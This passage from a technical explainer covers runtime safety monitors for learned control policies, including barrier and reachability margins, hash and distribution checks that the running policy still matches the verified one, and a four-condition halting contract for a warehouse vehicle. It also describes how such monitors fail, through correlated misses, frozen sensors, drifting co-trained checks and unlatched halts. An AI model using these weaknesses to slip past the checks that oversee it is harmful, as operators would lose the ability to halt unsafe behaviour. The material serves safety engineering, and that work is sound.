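On a wet floor, the robot's deceleration under braking might fall to 1 metre per second squared. That would double the braking distance and raise D to 2.8 metres, so the robot at 2.5 metres would already be too close. If the contract still uses 1.8 metres, the robot can hit the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second. A cautious designer would use the weakest braking the robot may encounter and accept that it will sometimes halt a metre earlier than necessary on a dry floor.

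The formula assumes that the robot holds its speed during the delay, but the policy is still in control then and might accelerate. An acceleration of 1 metre per second squared would raise D from 1.8 to about 2.2 metres. The formula also assumes that the obstacle stays still. A person walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second covers 1.3 metres in the 1.3 seconds the robot needs to stop, which raises D from 1.8 to 3.1 metres.

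Speed matters most, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 4 metres per second on the dry floor, D is 5.4 metres, three times the original figure. So a fixed distance threshold is either unsafe at high speed or needlessly strict at low speed.

### From one verified state to its neighbours

A monitor never knows the state exactly, so it needs a margin that holds for nearby states too. A Lipschitz constant L provides this. It limits how fast a function can change: the values of h at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. If h is verified to equal m at state x, then at any other state y

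h(y) ≥ m − L × (distance from x to y),

so h stays at zero or above everywhere within a distance m/L of x. With m = 0.6 and L = 2, the guarantee extends 0.3 units in every direction.

The car's reachability value is d − v²/2, so an error of 0.1 metres in position changes it by 0.1 metres. At speeds up to 4 metres per second, an error of 0.1 metres per second in speed can change it by almost 0.4 metres. A single L that covers both kinds of error therefore depends on how the designer scales metres against metres per second.

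Model error uses up the same allowance. If the true next state can differ from the predicted one by w, the true value of h can be lower than predicted by L × w. Over several steps, the errors compound. Suppose each step can stretch the gap between two nearby states by a factor of up to g. After k steps, the prediction can be wrong by

w × (1 + g + g² + … + gᵏ⁻¹).

With w = 0.01 and g = 1, the error after 20 steps is at most 0.2. With g = 1.1, it can reach 0.57, so a margin that covers the first case may be far too small for the second.

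*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) uses Lipschitz continuity in a filter for a flexible aircraft wing. The filter interpolates between actions that engineers certified beforehand, so it does not need to solve an optimisation problem during flight. Its safety guarantee covers only states near those in the training data.

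### Verifying a neural barrier function during operation

When the barrier function is a neural network, someone has to check that it meets the barrier conditions. One way is to test it on a grid of states and use a Lipschitz constant L to bound how much the values can change between grid points. For precision c in an n-dimensional unit cube, the grid needs about (L/c)ⁿ points. If L/c is 100 and the state has six dimensions, that is a trillion points. A path of length 1 through the same space needs only about 100.

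Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, exploit this difference by verifying the network only in the region the system could soon enter. Their monitor needs a model of the system and the limits on the policy's actions, but no access to the policy. At each step it does the following:

1. It computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time, called the lookahead horizon. If the region contains no unsafe state, the check ends.
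2. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for the barrier's boundary, where the network's output is zero.
3. It checks the barrier conditions around that boundary. The network is built from units that make it exactly linear within each of many small pieces of the state space, so in each piece the conditions reduce to linear inequalities that a computer can solve quickly.
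4. It moves on to neighbouring pieces that the system could reach, and triggers the fallback if any piece fails.

To guarantee safety for the next 4 seconds, the monitor must verify a period of 4 seconds plus two observation intervals, and finish before the next observation arrives. After one failure, its verdict stays negative, which suits a contract that halts a policy until someone restores it.

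Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another. The state has six dimensions, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier proved two small networks correct, in 50 and 253 seconds. It found a fault in a 16-layer network in 6 seconds, but could not determine within two hours whether an 8-layer network was correct.

The monitor raised no warning for either of the two correct networks in 323 simulated runs. For the faulty 16-layer network, it raised warnings in 5 runs with a 4-second horizon and in 181 runs with a 20-second horizon. Warnings for the 8-layer network also became much more common as the horizon grew. The average computation time stayed below 16 milliseconds per step, out of the 100 available. However, the guarantee requires every check to finish on time, so an engineer would also need to know the slowest case. Henzinger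 and colleagues acknowledge that checks can take longer near the boundary, where a late answer would do the most harm.

A warning means the certificate fails somewhere in the region the satellite might enter. The satellite wouldn't necessarily have entered an unsafe state, so the 181 warnings can't be counted as accidents avoided. For the same reason, a longer horizon isn't always better. If the fallback needs only 4 seconds, a 20-second horizon would halt the policy in 176 more runs because of flaws in the certificate that the satellite might never reach.

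### Verifying a learned reachability function by sampling

Engineers can compute a reachability function on a grid for small systems, but this becomes impractical beyond about five dimensions. A neural network can approximate the function, but it may assign positive values to unsafe states. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) corrects for this by raising the threshold above which a state counts as safe.

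They draw N random states from those the network rates above the current threshold and simulate each one under the controller that the network implies. If any simulation ends in a violation, the highest value the network gave to a failed state becomes the new threshold, and they draw a fresh sample above it. The procedure ends when a whole sample produces no violation. If

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

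then with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the states above the final threshold are unsafe. (This β is an error probability and has nothing to do with the β in the barrier conditions.) Lin and Bansal chose ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which requires 75,683 samples. The logarithm makes high confidence cheap, but each tenfold reduction in ε takes ten times as many samples.

They first tested the method on a simulated car that must avoid a circular obstacle, using a deliberately undertrained network. The procedure ended after four rounds with a threshold of 0.37, and the violation rate among a million new states above that threshold was 3 × 10⁻⁶. A well-trained network needed almost no correction and had a violation rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. For three cars that must avoid one another, a nine-dimensional problem, the correction removed 26% of the states the network had classified as safe and left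 a violation rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. All three violation rates were at least 30 times lower than the permitted 10⁻³.

A single correction for the whole state space can be stricter than necessary for many states. The undertrained network's worst errors were concentrated around one heading, but the higher threshold applied to every heading. When Lin and Bansal divided the states into ten groups by predicted error and corrected each group separately, the verified set grew by 35%.

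During operation, a monitor would only need to evaluate the network and subtract the threshold, which takes very little computation. The guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because it applies to a state drawn at random from the verified set, and a policy doesn't visit states at random. Up to one state in a thousand may be unsafe, and a robot will encounter those states on every trip if they all lie in a doorway it always uses.

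### Positive margins in unsafe states

All these margins depend on a model of the machine. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor predicts the satellite's motion with a simplified linear model, and Lin and Bansal test their network in simulations that use the equations it was trained on. If real brakes or thrusters are weaker than in the model, both kinds of margin will be too high, so agreement between them would not be independent evidence that either is correct. A monitor can at least compare each predicted state with the actual one, and stop relying on the margin when the difference exceeds the allowance for model error.

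A certificate can also assume more force than the actuators can deliver. For a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared, 10d − v² is a valid barrier function. Its value is 55 when the car is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 5 metres per second. The car in the earlier example can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 12.5 metres to stop from that speed. If it relied on this function, it would hit the wall despite starting with a large positive margin.

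Other certificates were never verified. Freire and Nicotra report that many practitioners take a function that is positive wherever no requirement is violated, call it a candidate barrier function, and tune it until the system performs well. The car's distance to the wall is such a function, and it stays positive until impact. Learned certificates carry the same risk until someone checks them. Statistical tests on observed trajectories can expose a bad certificate, and engineers can retrain it on the states where it fails.

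A proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L may be far above the true value. If the true L is 2 but engineers can prove only that it is below 50, a margin of 1 guarantees safety within 0.02 units instead of 0.5, and the monitor will raise many false alarms. Estimates of L from sampled states tend to be too low, because the steepest change in a sample can't exceed the steepest change overall. An estimate that is too low makes the guaranteed region too large. A contract should therefore record whether L was proved or estimated.

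When a candidate barrier function fails, there may be no action within the actuators' limits that satisfies the barrier condition. A filter that searches for the closest safe action then finds none, even though h may still be positive. The contract should treat this as a failed margin condition and hand control to the fallback at once.

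## How can a monitor tell whether the running policy still matches the one that was verified?

Failure rates and proofs apply to a particular policy. If a technician installs a newer network, or the policy keeps training during operation, the old evidence may no longer apply. The contract's policy alignment condition therefore requires the running policy to still agree with the policy or certificate that engineers verified.

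A monitor can check this agreement in three ways:

- confirm that the software and the weights, the numbers that training sets inside a network, are the approved ones
- measure how far the policy's action probabilities have moved
- test whether each action satisfies the certificate's condition

### Identity of the software and weights

When engineers verify the policy, they record a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the policy file's contents. The monitor recomputes the hash at start-up and after every update. If even one weight has changed, the new hash will almost certainly differ from the recorded one.

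The hash should cover the weights, the settings, the numerical libraries and the code that prepares the observations. If it covered only the weights, it would still match after a new camera driver swapped the red and blue channels, even though the network would now be receiving images unlike any it was trained on. Even with the fuller hash, a match shows only that the right files are in storage, and the processor might be running something else.

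If the policy runs on another company's servers, the monitor can't inspect the policy file and can only examine outputs. Researchers have built output-based tests for language models. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests whether samples from the served model and samples from a reference come from the same distribution. *DiFR* (2025) fixes the sampling seed, so a trusted copy of the model should reproduce the output almost exactly.

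### Closeness of action probabilities

An identity check rejects every change, including harmless ones. A more tolerant check uses the total variation distance again, this time between the two policies' action probabilities. If this distance is at most d in every state, it limits how much the failure probability can change over a run of T steps:

1. Start two copies of the machine in the same state and expose them to the same random disturbances. One follows the verified policy and the other follows the running policy.
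2. Draw the two actions jointly, so that each has the right probabilities for its own policy and they agree as often as possible. They then agree with probability at least 1 − d. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) uses a lemma of this kind.
3. As long as the actions agree, both copies remain in the same state, so step 2 applies again. All T actions agree with probability at least (1 − d)ᵀ, which is at least 1 − T × d.
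4. If all the actions agree, either both copies fail or neither does. The two failure probabilities therefore differ by at most T × d.

A paper on wireless relays, *Reinforcement Learning Based Robust Policy Design for Relay and Power Optimization* (2022), proves the same linear growth for the distance between state distributions.

The bound, T × d, quickly becomes too loose to be useful as the number of steps grows. If the verified policy turns left 50% of the time and the running policy 49%, d is 0.01. Over 200 steps the bound is 2, but a probability can't change by more than 1. To guarantee a change of at most 0.1 percentage points over those 200 steps, d must be at most 0.001/200, or 0.000005.

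Sampling can hardly establish a difference that small. Suppose the verified policy chooses each of two actions exactly half the time. After n draws from the running policy, the estimate of either action's probability has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Reducing that error to 0.000005 in a single state takes ten billion draws.

Engineers can replay recorded runs of the verified policy and use the same random numbers to draw actions from it and from the new policy, so that identical policies never disagree. A shared seed helps in *DiFR* for the same reason. If 2,995 independent runs produce no disagreement, the chance of a disagreement in another run is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But passing this test takes about 600,000 identical decisions in a row, and an update that changes none of them is hardly worth installing. Testing the new policy's failure rate directly would take just as many runs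 without a failure, and it would risk crashes that replay avoids.

If the monitor can read both networks' probabilities, it can calculate d exactly. It could add up the distances during a run and halt the policy before the total passes 0.001. The chance that the running policy departs from the verified one before the halt would then be at most 0.1%. A single step with d = 0.01 would trigger the halt, even if the change were harmless.

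Total variation is also a poor measure for policies that output one exact command. If one policy outputs a steering angle of 10.00 degrees and the other outputs 10.01, the distance between them is 1, the maximum, because the two angles are different actions.

*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) instead requires that no action be more than r times as likely under the new policy as under the verified one, so the failure probability can grow by a factor of at most rᵀ. If the verified policy fails in at most 0.1% of runs and another 0.1% is allowed, that figure can double, so r can be about 1.0035 over 200 steps. This permits a total variation distance of up to 0.35% per step, about 700 times the earlier limit. The ratio rule can be looser because it forbids any action that the verified policy would never take, while the T × d bound must cover the case where such an action is fatal.

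In an experiment by Cloete and colleagues, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. The theoretical bound on the failure rate rose from 0.9% for the original policy to 100% at a ratio of about 1.25, even though they had cut the control frequency tenfold to keep the number of steps low. Over the same range, bounds computed from 1,000 test episodes stayed near 2.5%. A contract that relied on the theoretical bound would therefore have halted policies that performed well in tests.

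### SafeAdapt's certified region

The bounds above treat every change of action as potentially fatal because they don't account for which actions are dangerous. *SafeAdapt* adds that information by having engineers label each state-action pair that could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. A state is safety-critical if at least one of its actions is labeled. The policy always takes its most likely action, and that action must be safe in every safety-critical state.

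The method then searches for the largest certified region around the verified weights, a box in which each weight may vary within its own interval. To certify a box, it passes intervals instead of single numbers through the network, which gives a lower bound on the total probability of the safe actions for every network in the box. During later training, the method resets any weight that leaves its interval to the nearest limit. A monitor could check that the running policy is still in the box by comparing each weight with its two limits, which is almost as easy as checking a hash.

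The lower bound has to exceed a threshold. If a state's m safe actions have a total probability above m/(m + 1), the most likely of them has a probability above 1/(m + 1). The unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(m + 1), so the most likely action overall is safe. *SafeAdapt* uses M/(1 + M) as the threshold for all states, where M is the largest number of safe actions in any safety-critical state.

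Below the threshold, the total can be misleading, as the paper shows with a state that has two safe actions and one unsafe action:

| | Safe action 1 | Safe action 2 | Unsafe action | Safe total | Most likely action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Safe action 1 |
| After the update | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.61 | Unsafe action |

The update raises the total probability of the safe actions, but it shifts so much of that probability from the first safe action to the second that the unsafe action becomes the most likely. A monitor that tracked only the total would record an improvement. The threshold here is 2/3, so the method would have certified neither version.

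The update's effect also depends on how the machine selects its actions. If it always takes the most likely action, the update changes its choice in this state from safe to unsafe. If it draws actions at random according to their probabilities, the update reduces the chance of an unsafe choice from 40% to 39%. The certificate covers only a machine that always takes the most likely action. With random draws, a total probability of safe actions just above 2/3 would still allow an unsafe action almost a third of the time.

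In one experiment, a policy learned to cross a 4 × 4 grid with holes and then trained on a second grid with the holes in different places. The results are averages over ten training runs. After ordinary retraining, the policy still chose safe actions in 88% of the first grid's safety-critical states, but only 10% of its trajectories there were safe. A standard method that penalises changes to important weights raised these figures to 94% and 60%. *SafeAdapt* kept both at 100%, and all three methods solved the second grid every time. On an 8 × 8 grid, *SafeAdapt*'s safety figures stayed at 100%, but its success rate on the new layout fell to 88%, while the other methods reached 100%.

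A second environment, where the policy collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones, shows why test runs may not be enough. After retraining with either of the other methods, the policies were still safe in every run on the original task, but they would have chosen an unsafe action in about 7% of the safety-critical states. The runs didn't reveal this because the policies never took those actions during them.

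The certificate requires a finite list of states, which is practical for a small grid but not for camera images. It also guarantees safety only on the original task, so a policy can stay inside the certified region and still step into a hole on a new grid.

### Whether each action satisfies the certificate

For a certificate such as the car's h, the monitor can predict the state that the policy's next action would produce and test the barrier condition before the action takes effect. This check doesn't depend on which network proposed the action. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor needs no access to the policy, so it could keep working after a policy update.

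*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) distinguishes a property violation, in which the system breaks a requirement, from a certificate violation, in which one of the certificate's conditions fails. If there are no certificate violations, there are no property violations, but a certificate condition can fail while the system is still safe.

Cao and colleagues monitor certificates whose values are low in safe conditions and at least 1 outside the safe set. These values must not rise on average from one step to the next. When the machine is subject to random disturbances, a single rise proves little, so the monitor accumulates evidence from step to step and raises an alarm as soon as that evidence crosses a threshold.

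### Unchanged but unsafe, changed but safer

Cao and colleagues tested their monitor on a robot arm controlled by a pre-trained network that turns images and written instructions into movements. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the network's movement commands by 90 or 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. In 83 of 180 runs with these faults (46.11%), the arm left its permitted workspace. The network never changed, so an identity check would have passed every time, and the total variation distance would have been zero. The T × d bound assumes that the environment stays the same, but these faults changed it. Cloete and colleagues' theorem can cover changes in the environment, but only if engineers know an upper limit on how much more likely each outcome has become, and in service they rarely will.

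The certificate check did respond, with alarms in 137 of the 180 runs and none in runs without a fault.

The researchers then used the recorded runs to correct the policy's outputs. With the corrected policy, the arm left the workspace in one of 180 runs (0.56%) and completed its task in 101 runs, up from 12. An identity check would have rejected this much safer policy. But the corrected policy was tested with the same faults and starting positions as the original, so the result doesn't show how it would perform with others.

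Certificate checks can also reject a safe system. In a simpler simulation, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that made a valid certificate invalid. The monitor raised alarms in 47.27% of a million runs, although the system never left the safe set. The alarms stopped when they retrained the certificate without changing the system. The monitor had correctly detected an invalid certificate, but it would have been wrong to treat its alarms as warnings about the policy. A contract therefore has to specify whether losing the proof alone justifies a halt, even when nothing dangerous has happened.

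### Policies that learn in use

A policy that learns during operation fails a strict identity check at its first update. The simplest fix is to allow updates only between periods of operation. Cao and colleagues keep the policy and certificate fixed within each episode and update them afterwards. Engineers can then verify each new version and record its hash. They also need new evidence about its failure rate, unless they can prove that it is close enough to the old version for the old rate to still apply.

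If the contract allows continuous learning, the monitor should always compare the running policy with the verified one, not the previous version. A hundred updates that each move the policy by 0.000005 could together move it by 0.0005, a hundred times the allowance.

The standard of comparison must also stay fixed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tests each action against a learned estimate of future safety costs and corrects any action that fails. An action may raise the expected cost only while that cost is below a set tolerance. The networks that make this estimate train together with the policy, which is reasonable for a filter that guides learning. But in a halting contract, the policy and the estimate could drift together and the check would still pass.

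A certified region like *SafeAdapt*'s avoids both problems because its limits come from the verified weights. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the region contains a policy that can do the new job. If a fault reverses a robot arm's commands, a policy has to send roughly the opposite commands to move the arm correctly. Any check that keeps the policy close to the verified one is likely to block that correction, so engineers would have to halt the old policy and verify the corrected one as a new policy.

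## How do the four conditions become one contract?

The simplest way to combine the conditions is to require all of them at once. Let U be the upper bound on the policy's failure rate, C the coverage of the evidence, M the safety margin, and A the policy's agreement with the verified version. The policy may run only while

U ≤ u and C ≥ c and M ≥ m and A ≥ a,

where the lower-case letters are limits that engineers fix in advance. To make a halt last, the monitor also stores a permission value, which starts at 1. The first time any condition fails, the monitor sets it to 0, and only a person can set it back.

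For a warehouse vehicle, the contract might look like this, with limits chosen for illustration:

| Condition | Reading | Limit | New reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical safety | 95% upper bound on the share of runs that fail | at most 0.1% | after each day's runs |
| Coverage | familiarity of the current conditions, from 0 to 1 | at least 0.2 | every second |
| Safety margin | measured distance to the nearest obstacle minus the halting distance D | at least 0 metres | every 0.1 seconds |
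| Policy alignment | 1 if the software's hash matches the approved one, otherwise 0 | 1 | at start-up and after every update |

Fast checks take little compute. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu's monitor for a taxiing aircraft typically updates once or ten times a second. Cao and colleagues needed an average of only 0.43 milliseconds per step to evaluate and monitor a robot arm's certificate. The failure bound changes slowly because it can't be updated until runs finish, and one clean run hardly moves it. The contract therefore combines a distance measured a tenth of a second ago with a failure rate from yesterday.

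Engineers can compute coverage, a share of operating conditions, only from logs. A monitor can't use that share to decide whether to halt now, so the table uses a familiarity score for the present conditions. Untested conditions, like the fog in the earlier example, can raise the failure rate by as much as their share of operation. If the monitor halts the policy in unfamiliar conditions, the 0.1% bound again applies to the remaining runs, provided that the monitor recognises those conditions and the remaining mix of conditions matches the tests.

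### Why not use a weighted score?

Averaging the four conditions could let the policy run even when one of them has failed. For example, engineers could convert each reading to a score between 0 and 1 and let the policy run while the average is above 0.7. A vehicle about to hit a shelf (0) would then keep driving if it had a perfect record (1), familiar surroundings (0.95) and approved software (1), because its average would be 0.74.

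Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. With equal weights, the threshold must be above 0.75 to halt every vehicle with a margin of zero, but it would then also halt a vehicle that scores 0.75 on all four conditions and may be safe. Giving the margin more weight makes failures of the other conditions harder to catch. If the margin counts for 70% and the others for 10% each, a vehicle with unapproved software can still score 0.9.

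Averaging the four conditions doesn't make sense because they concern different things. A good failure record can't shorten the braking distance, and it is weak evidence if the software has changed since the tests. Averaging makes sense for several readings of the same quantity, such as two sensors' measurements of one distance, because their errors can cancel out.

Requiring every condition all the time can be too strict, however. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, discuss an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Its safety proof assumes, among other things, that the obstacle detector never misses an obstacle and never reports one that isn't there. While the detector is reporting an obstacle, the assumption about misses is irrelevant. While it reports none,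 the assumption about false reports is irrelevant, and so is the limit on errors in the obstacle's distance. The contract therefore needs one set of assumptions for each case, joined by "or". (The formula printed in the paper swaps the assumptions about missed and false obstacles, which contradicts its own explanation.)

Conditional safety certificates express this kind of logic in a form that machines can evaluate during operation. Like Müller's platoon contracts, they tie each guarantee to current demands. According to *Digital Dependability Identities* (2021), they can also use runtime evidence from any analysis that gives a yes-or-no result.

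*Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) applies these certificates to search drones and describes the published system most similar to the four-condition contract. The system combines estimates of component reliability, a comparison of camera images with training images, navigation accuracy, and cyber-attack detection. Depending on which guarantees hold, a drone continues its mission, holds its position or returns to base, and the default is an emergency landing. But the reliability estimates cover parts such as batteries and rotors, not how often a learned policy fails, and none of the technologies compares the running network with a verified version.

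### Combining uncertain monitors

A monitor often can't tell for certain whether a condition holds, so *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) uses probabilities. Engineers first prove the system safe under stated assumptions. They then build a monitor that estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and combine the estimates into an overall confidence that the proof applies.

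The paper compares multiplying and averaging the probability estimates for two assumptions that must both hold. If one monitor reports 0.98 and the other 0.05, the product is about 0.05 and the plain average about 0.52. The product of two probabilities cannot exceed the lower one, so a high product means both readings are high.

This property leads to a limit on overconfidence. If the two monitors' readings can be wrong by at most e₁ and e₂, and their product is x, then both assumptions hold with a probability of at least

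(x − e₁)(x − e₂),

as long as neither bracket is negative. For a product of 0.9 and errors of 0.05, that is 0.85², or about 72%. The proof covers only two monitors, and it requires the assumptions to be independent of each other at any given combined reading. For averages, the paper shows that no general limit of this kind exists under the same conditions.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested both methods in simulation on an underpowered car that had to climb a hill within 110 steps and an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. Some runs broke the proofs' assumptions, for example with a steeper hill or a jammed fin. The researchers sorted the combined readings into ten ranges and compared the readings in each range with how often the system was actually safe. In the worst range, the weighted average overstated the chance of safety by 47 percentage points for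 the car and 42 for the underwater vehicle. The product overstated it by about 18 points for both, which is still a large error for a system that decides whether to halt.

A formula fitted to recordings in which both monitors ran together did better still. It removed the overstatement for the car and reduced it to 14 points for the underwater vehicle. Engineers can use this method only if they have such recordings.

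### What dependence changes

Multiplying probabilities is exact only if the conditions are independent. If each of four conditions holds 97% of the time, the product is 88.5%. The true probability that all four hold is between 88%, if their failures never coincide, and 97%, if they always do, so the product is a reasonable estimate. If each condition holds only 75% of the time, the product is 32%, but the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 75%.

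Assumptions about the same component are almost always correlated. In the underwater vehicle, a blurry sonar image can cause a missed obstacle, a false detection or a meaningless distance measurement. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore propose a single probability model for each component instead of multiplying its monitors' readings.

Dependence is more dangerous when engineers rely on one monitor to catch what another misses. If two monitors each miss 5% of dangerous situations, and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.25%. But if they use the same camera, a dirty lens might blind both, and they could both miss as many as 5%.

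Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured this kind of overlap in pairs of language-model agents in which one hands work to the other. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different vendor did not reduce it significantly further. Two monitors that each missed 5% of dangers and overlapped as much as the same-model agents would both miss the same 4.7% of dangers, about 19 times the figure for independent monitors. Sensor monitors may overlap less than copies of a language model, so engineers have to measure the overlap in their own system.

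The same paper shows how to use such measurements without assuming independence. It calculates the lowest overall reliability consistent with how often the components succeeded alone and together. For a four-stage system, ten measured quantities supported a reliability of at least 24.6%, and fourteen raised that minimum to 41.2%. Both figures are low, but if a fitted model of the dependence is wrong, its lower limit can stay above the true reliability even as more data makes that limit look more precise.

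### Dividing the false-alarm budget

Suppose each of the four monitors has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm during a shift. The chance of at least one false alarm is then at most 4%, whether or not the monitors are independent. If they are, it is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. At 4%, a vehicle that works 250 shifts a year would average ten shifts with a false alarm.

Engineers can also start from an acceptable total for false halts and divide it among the monitors. The total depends on how much harm a false halt does compared with a missed danger. The shares need not be equal. A hash check almost never raises an unexpected alarm, because the software changes only when someone installs an update. Most of its share can go to the margin monitor, which depends on noisy sensors.

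All the shares must refer to the same period. A margin monitor that checks ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. To guarantee a limit of 1% per shift by adding up the chances, engineers would need a false-alarm chance below one in 28.8 million per check. Cao and colleagues avoid this calculation by limiting the chance of a false alarm over a whole episode, however often the monitor checks. But if a vehicle makes 40 trips in a shift and each trip is an episode, a 1% limit per trip allows up to 40% per shift. To keep the shift limit at 1%, each trip's limit would have to be 0.025%.

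### Old readings, warnings and latches

Every reading needs a time stamp and a maximum age, and the monitor should treat an expired or missing reading as a failed condition. The vehicle's speed determines the maximum age for the safety margin. At 2 metres per second, a margin of 0.7 metres is gone after 0.35 seconds without a new reading. A failure bound can remain valid for a day or longer. Sometimes a missing signal is itself dangerous. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a monitor on NASA drones that warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

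Time stamps don't catch every fault. A frozen camera may keep sending the same image with new time stamps. The measured distance then stays the same, the aisle looks familiar, and all four conditions hold while the vehicle drives towards a shelf. The monitor can detect this by comparing the images with the wheels' rotation. At 2 metres per second, the distance to the shelf should shrink by 0.2 metres between checks.

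Separate thresholds for warnings and halts reduce unnecessary stops. A warning at a margin of 1 metre might make the vehicle slow from 2 metres per second to 1. That reduces the halting distance D from 1.8 to 0.75 metres, so the vehicle can often continue without halting. The warning can end automatically once the margin has recovered.

A monitor can also delay a warning until a problem has lasted for some time. In He and colleagues' example, a neural network estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway. One rule raises an alarm if the heading error exceeds 10 degrees and hasn't fallen to 8 degrees or less within about ten seconds. The monitor ignores brief errors because the steering controller corrects them. Bhardwaj and colleagues make a similar distinction for software agents. A single violation of a hard constraint breaks the contract, but an agent may violate a soft constraint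 if it recovers within a set number of steps.

The rule for halting on a low margin can't include a ten-second wait, because the vehicle would travel 20 metres in that time. Even a short delay to confirm the reading has to count towards D.

The permission value matters most after the vehicle has stopped. At rest, D shrinks to the 0.2-metre allowance for sensing error. If the vehicle brakes slightly better than expected, its margin is positive again within seconds, and an unlatched switch would let the policy resume driving toward the same shelf.

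### One vehicle in four situations

The table shows how the four conditions would respond during a normal shift and under each of three faults. "Holds" means the monitor raises no alarm, whether or not it should.

| Situation | Empirical safety | Coverage | Safety margin | Policy alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal shift | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Wet floor | holds | holds, unless it includes floor moisture | fails, if the monitor allows for weaker braking | holds |
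| Software update | fails, if the run count restarts | holds | holds | fails |
| Unfamiliar aisle | holds | fails | holds, perhaps wrongly | holds |

**Normal shift.** The vehicle has completed 5,000 runs with one failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.095% on the failure rate, just within the limit. A second failure would raise the bound to about 0.126% and halt the policy. Only this condition would detect a policy that was simply worse than the tests suggested, such as one that occasionally dropped a load in a familiar aisle.

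In the earlier wet-floor example, a vehicle 2.5 metres from an obstacle is already too close to stop, but a monitor that assumes a dry floor lets it continue. The margin condition fails only if the contract assumes wet-floor braking or the monitor has detected that the vehicle slows down less than expected. The failure record would respond only after an accident, up to a day later, and the hash would still match.

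Suppose a technician installs a software update overnight. The hash check fails at start-up, before the vehicle moves. The coverage and margin conditions still pass because the aisles and distances haven't changed. The failure bound depends on how the contract counts runs. If it counts them per software version, the new version has no runs, so the upper bound is 100% and this condition fails too. If it counts them per vehicle, the bound stays at 0.095% but describes software that is no longer installed.

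**Unfamiliar aisle.** The warehouse opens a new section where reflective film covers the pallets. The nearest test record is three standard widths away, so the familiarity score is about 0.01, far below the limit of 0.2. The failure bound and the hash are unchanged. The margin may be badly wrong, because the film could deflect the range sensor's beam and make a pallet seem farther away. The 0.2-metre allowance for sensing error may not cover this, because engineers set it from measurements in the old aisles.

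On the wet floor and in the new aisle, only one condition's monitor can be relied on to detect the hazard. If it misses, the other three provide no backup. Engineers therefore can't multiply the four miss rates to get a tiny overall rate. They have to identify which monitor would detect each hazard, and add a second one with a different sensor where a miss would be intolerable.

### Task safety contracts for robots

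Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, also require every condition to hold, but their conditions concern a particular task. A language model turns a spoken or written command into a plan for the robot, and the contract limits what the robot may do while carrying it out. It has three parts:

- invariants, which must hold in every state
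- guards, which must hold before a particular kind of action
- abort conditions, which describe dangers and stop the robot if they become true

For a robot that brings someone hot coffee, an invariant might require the cup to have a lid on throughout the task. A guard might require the person to be seated before the robot hands over the cup, and an abort condition might be that a child is close to the robot's arm.

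A language model first lists the hazards of the command, the surroundings and the person the robot serves. Software then matches each hazard to a template written by people, and fixed rules authorise, reject or defer the task. If a hazard has no matching template, the rules defer the task until someone adds a template, which acts as a simple coverage condition. For an authorised task, the software combines the templates' conditions into a contract and checks the robot's plan against it. If repeated repairs can't make the plan comply, the system rejects the task.

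During the task, a monitor checks guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions both before and after. Any violation halts the robot, and the monitor rejects every later action, even if the language model generates a new plan.

The measured results concern the decision to authorise a task, which comes before the robot moves. On a benchmark of 230 commands that Obi and colleagues compiled, their system authorised 92.8% of the safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones. Two earlier systems based on safety constraints authorised 26% and 39% of the unsafe commands. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two older general-purpose models, also authorised no unsafe commands, but they authorised only 51.8% and 12.0% of the safe ones. In a household simulator, the new system blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while one of the constraint-based systems authorised 28.

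Accepting none of 100 unsafe commands is a good result, but if the commands were a random sample, the true acceptance rate could still be almost 3% at 95% confidence. There is less evidence for the runtime contract. Obi and colleagues tried it on a physical robot and called the invariants a useful safeguard, but they reported no numbers for violations caught, dangers missed or unnecessary halts.

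## When should the alarm fire?

The warehouse contract halts the policy the first time a reading crosses its limit. Noisy readings will eventually cross almost any limit by chance, causing the monitor to halt a safe policy. Making the limit harder to cross or waiting longer before halting reduces these false alarms, but also delays the alarm when the danger is real.

### How a 0.1% error rate becomes 36 false alarms an hour

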